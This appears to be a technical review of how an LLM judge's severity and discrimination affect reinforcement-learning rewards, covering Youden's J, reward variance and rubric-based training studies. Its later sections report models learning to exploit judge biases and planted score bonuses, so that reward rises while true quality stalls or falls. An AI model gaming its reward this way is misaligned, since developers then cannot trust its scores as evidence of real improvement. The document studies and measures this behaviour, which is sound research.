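J is Youden's J. If J is positive, training moves probability from bad answers to good ones. If J is 0, training has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, it makes the model worse. With p for the model's current share of bad answers and η for the learning rate, the model's speed of change is

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Learning is slow when nearly all the answers are good or nearly all are bad. Even with a perfect judge, learning is about 4.6 times as fast when half the answers are bad as when 90% are.

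Rad and colleagues call J the judge's net discriminative power, but J also depends on severity. The table assumes that half of the answers are good. Every row except the last uses the judge from the signal detection example, whose sensitivity (d′) is 1.5. The last row uses a more discriminating judge, with a d′ of 2.5.

| Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | J | σ | Gap (J/σ) | Groups of eight with identical rewards |
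|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 3% |
| 77% | 23% | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.09 | 1% |
| 60% | 11% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 66% |
| 90% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.58 | 1% |

The lenient judge in the first row and the strict one in the third would train a model at almost the same speed. Switching from the lenient judge to the strict one nearly halves the pass rate, which would appear as a large drop in average reward, but changes the gap by only 0.01. Better discrimination raises the gap by about half.

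Extreme severity greatly weakens the training signal. In the fourth row, the judge passes about 5% of all answers, so all eight answers fail in 66% of groups. Every reward in such a group equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. The formula J/σ understates this loss because it assumes a very large group. If we count uninformative groups as zero, the average gap in groups of eight is about 0.93 for the lenient judge in the first row and 0.24 for the very severe one.

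The best cutoff depends on how good the model already is. If only 10% of answers are good, the strict judge, which passes 60% of good answers and 11% of bad ones, has a gap of 1.36, against 0.98 for the lenient judge. If 90% are good, the lenient judge has the larger gap, 1.37 against 0.99. This happens because standardization gives the rarer verdict more weight. When good answers are rare, a strict judge's passes are rare and fairly trustworthy, so the few answers that pass are strongly reinforced. About a quarter of groups of eight would then contain no passes, but the strict judge's average gap would still be larger, at about 1.1 against 0.9.

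In the signal detection model with equal spreads, severity alone can never make J negative, because good answers always pass more often than bad ones. Unequal spreads remove that guarantee. Suppose the evidence for good answers has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, while the evidence for bad answers has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With a cutoff of 4, the judge passes 0.6% of the good answers and 2.3% of the bad ones. A very demanding judge could therefore train a model in the wrong direction if the few answers with the strongest evidence are bad ones that look convincing.

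### Random errors in a programming reward

Rad and colleagues tested their theory on Python problems, with unit tests in place of an LLM judge. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 problems using GRPO with groups of eight, and flipped the test results at random to simulate an unreliable judge. They ran each condition five times, with 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

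| J | Right programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 (strict errors) | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 (lenient errors) | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

As predicted, training helped when J was clearly positive, did almost nothing when J was 0, and nearly destroyed the model's ability when J was −0.1. The limit on answer length may have caused some of that collapse. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model tends to write longer answers, and that their software gave answers over the limit a reward of 0 even if they were right.

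The two conditions with a J of 0.3 come closest to testing how severity affects training. They have the same sensitivity and opposite criteria, and the strict one did better by 1.4 percentage points. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are more harmful than false failures. They connect this to their result that errors eventually disappear faster when the judge never fails a good answer, but that result favours the lenient condition.

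The paper's formula for the gap explains the finding better. When 12.8% of programs are correct, J/σ is 1.56 for the strict errors and 0.68 for the lenient ones. If all problems were equally hard, about 73% of groups would contain no pass under the strict errors. Even after allowing for this, the strict condition leads by about 0.75 to 0.60. This explanation implies that the advantage of strictness would shrink and then reverse as the model improved, but a single comparison between two extreme conditions cannot confirm that.

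The paper's title refers to its claim that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate, so that any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy. The runs were too short to show this, as the authors acknowledge. The claim also depends on errors being unrelated to the content of the answer. A real judge tends to make the same mistake on similar answers, and a model can learn to produce such answers. The judge's J may then fall during training, even if it was high on the answers the developer tested beforehand.

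### Reward variance

Graded rewards can fail to teach for a similar reason. Razin and colleagues studied reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies among the answers that the current model is likely to write to a task. They prove that the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten. Pairwise accuracy does not appear in the expression. A reward model can rank every pair correctly but give almost the same reward to every answer that the model being trained is likely to produce. Razin and colleagues show that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every comparison wrong but gives a very high reward to one good answer.

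In their main experiment, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A separate high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences. One of the training rewards ranked answers exactly as this reference did, but with smaller differences between their scores. After the researchers put all the rewards on a common scale, this one had a variance of 0.11 and an accuracy of 100%. The reward models trained on preference data had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers.

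The squeezed reward improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate rewards. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement, while accuracy on the model's own answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with the inaccurate rewards the true quality stopped improving sooner and sometimes fell.

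Reward variance depends on the model being trained as well as on the judge. A rubric that separates a weak model's answers well may give every answer from a stronger model full marks. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the language model being trained. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own reward the most, but true quality did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

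The squeezed reward is a useful model of a judge prompt that changes the scores but not the ranking, though it exaggerates the problem for GRPO. Razin and colleagues ran that experiment with RLOO, which subtracts an average from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, which restores a uniformly squeezed group of rewards to its normal spread. The division cannot help when all the rewards are equal, and when the real differences are small, it also magnifies random variation in the judge's scores.

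Severity alone can therefore affect GRPO with graded scores mainly through ceilings and floors. Suppose a judge gives 95% of answers the top score of 5. If the scores are independent, 66% of groups of eight contain only 5s. A harsher prompt that cuts the share of 5s to 50% reduces this to 0.4%, and the model can learn from tasks that previously gave no training signal. If an even harsher prompt leads the judge to give 95% of answers a 1, 66% of groups contain only 1s.

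A harsher prompt may help training by moving scores off the ceiling or hurt it by pushing them to the floor. An exam judge that gives every student 0, for example, would provide no training signal. Scores may also stay at the ceiling, as the relevance scores from Overton's judge did even under the harsh prompt. The judge's underlying discrimination can be the same in all three cases.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) detects this problem in a training run by measuring the average share of pairs with equal rewards within a group and the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. Both statistics tell us more about severity than the average reward does, but neither shows whether the remaining differences are correct.

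### Five judges, one rubric

Recent training experiments with LLM judges have not varied the harshness of the prompt. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) came close in *Judging the Judges*, a separate paper from the study of school writing with the same title. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific tasks with five judges, using the same rubrics and judge prompt for each, and tested the medical models on the English part of HealthBench.

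The untrained model scored 0.257. After training, scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o-mini. The judges differ in severity, discrimination and bias toward long answers, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Some of the spread may also be chance. Across slight changes to one setting of a two-judge reward, the validation score went from 0.235 to 0.365 and then to 0.337, which suggests that scores vary considerably between training runs.

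The paper does contain direct evidence about leniency, from further runs in which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both rated every answer from 1 to 5. They disagreed strongly on about 25% of 25,600 answers, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. In one, the rubric required the answer to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The answer argued the opposite, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. A judge that misses this violation cannot give answers a higher rating for avoiding it, so the difference between the judges is more than a constant offset.

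It is unclear whether the lenient judge trained worse models. The models trained with GPT-4o-mini and with an older DeepSeek model, V3.1, scored almost the same on HealthBench, at 0.339 and 0.338. But GPT-4o-mini also graded those answers. When a judge from another family regraded them, the scores were 0.308 and 0.332. On the scientific test, which has fixed correct answers, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored higher, 0.400 against 0.345.

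The paper's method for handling disagreement between judges can bring severity back into GRPO unnoticed. When two judges' ratings of an answer differ by more than a set amount, about 1.2 points in the main medical runs, the method gives that answer the group's average reward, so it has no effect on training. This improved the best medical score from 0.330 to 0.364. But the rule compares absolute ratings. If one judge were 1.5 points harsher than the other on every answer, the two would rank the answers identically, yet the rule would discard them all. Subtracting each judge's group average before comparing the ratings would avoid this.

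The settings listed for these runs include standardization within groups, but "reward scaling" is switched off. If that means the software didn't divide by the standard deviation, judges that used a narrower range of scores also produced smaller updates, which could also help explain the differences between judges.

*QUBRIC* (2026) also changed only the judge, and its three judges produced models of similar quality. Qwen3-235B gave slightly fewer groups in which every answer passed or every answer failed, and Claude Sonnet rewarded longer answers. The result shows that changing the judge need not change the outcome much, but with only three judges that differ in several ways, it does not show that severity is harmless.

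### Separating the pass rate from repeatable differences

*RAR²* comes closest to building the distinction between severity and discrimination into the reward. The judge gives five separate verdicts on whether each of 16 answers meets each criterion. The method then estimates a mean pass rate μ and an intraclass correlation φ for each criterion. The pass rate reflects both the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the judge. The correlation reflects how much of the variation in verdicts is between answers rather than between repeated calls on the same answer.

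With K verdicts per answer, the share of the variance in the average verdicts that comes from consistent differences is

ρ = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

The method keeps a criterion if ρ is likely enough to be at least one half, or if the evidence is too weak to decide. With five verdicts per answer, ρ is at least one half when φ is at least 1/6. The method needs more than one verdict per answer because a single verdict gives no information about φ.

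The pass rate still matters indirectly. The variance from consistent differences is μ(1 − μ)φ, so at the same φ, a criterion that half of the answers meet has about five times as much of this variance as one that 5% meet. A very severe judge would also leave too few passes to estimate φ well.

*RAR²* raised the average score over five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 43.9% to 47.5% for one with 30 billion. The comparison method also averaged five verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria and not just from the extra calls. The method also beat the alternatives at every setting when Yin and colleagues varied how much the judge reasoned before each verdict. This is good evidence that repeatable differences make better rewards. Yin and colleagues did not vary the judge's harshness, so the experiments provide no evidence about severity.

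Removing the randomness from the judge's output made its verdicts more stable, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when it reasoned at length.

### When the reward rises but quality may not

A rising reward can mean that a model's answers are improving or that the model has learned what its judge overrates. Rao and Callison-Burch used a second judge to check which was happening. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on tasks with detailed instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring each answer against about seven criteria. The average score from Gemini on 81 validation tasks rose from 0.756 to 0.795. When the second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored new answers from the original and trained models, the gain was only 0.023, which could be due to chance.

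The researchers had also picked the best of ten checkpoints on the same 81 tasks, which tends to inflate the 0.039 gain. They did not vary or control either judge's severity. A constant difference in severity would not affect the gains, since each judge scored both models, but a judge that uses a narrower range of scores would give a smaller gain for the same improvement. The two gains therefore can't be compared directly as measures of improvement.

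*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks how lenient the training judge is relative to a stronger judge. Every 20 training steps, the stronger judge regrades the model's answers, and the paper records the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. If the training judge were simply more lenient, this share might be high from the start and stay fairly steady. A share that grows during training suggests that the model is learning to write answers that the training judge wrongly accepts.

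In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a weakness. They added a fixed bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a certain superficial feature, and trained a small model with GRPO. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to exploit the bonus. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On tests of the skill they were being trained for, the models also did worse than a model trained without the bonus.

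The bonus acts as leniency towards answers with a particular feature. If Wang and colleagues had added it to every answer, it would have had no effect under GRPO. It affects training only while some answers in a group have the feature and others do not, so its effect ends once every answer has the feature, by which time the model has learned the habit. The researchers varied the size of the bonus but not the judge's overall severity.

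A more capable judge reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared small judges that reasoned before scoring with small judges that did not. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges gained reward faster, but their scores from a stronger judge fell very low. With the reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores peaked higher and fell less.

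A judge that applies a rubric perfectly may still reward the wrong thing if the rubric is incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a medical model with a strong judge, then had a panel of leading models compare its answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of tasks when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The training judge may have discriminated very well by the rubric's criteria, and applying those criteria more strictly would not have added the missing ones.

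### The missing comparison

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that compared training with a strict judge prompt to training with a lenient one, with everything else, including the judge and the criteria, held fixed. Shen and colleagues' refined rubrics are hard to satisfy and led to better models, but they changed the content of the criteria as well as their difficulty. Rad and colleagues' mirror-image conditions isolate severity, but they use random errors instead of a judge.

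A useful experiment would compare at least three versions of the reward, using scores from a neutral prompt, scores from a strict prompt, and neutral scores remapped to match the strict scores' distribution without changing their order. The neutral scores would need to be averaged over several calls, because remapping cannot separate tied answers. If the strict and remapped scores produced equally good models, and both produced better models than the plain neutral scores, then strictness would have helped only by using the scale better. If the strict scores also produced better models than the remapped scores, the strict prompt would have improved the ranking of answers. Each version would need several training runs, and people or checks independent of all the prompts would have to grade the final models.
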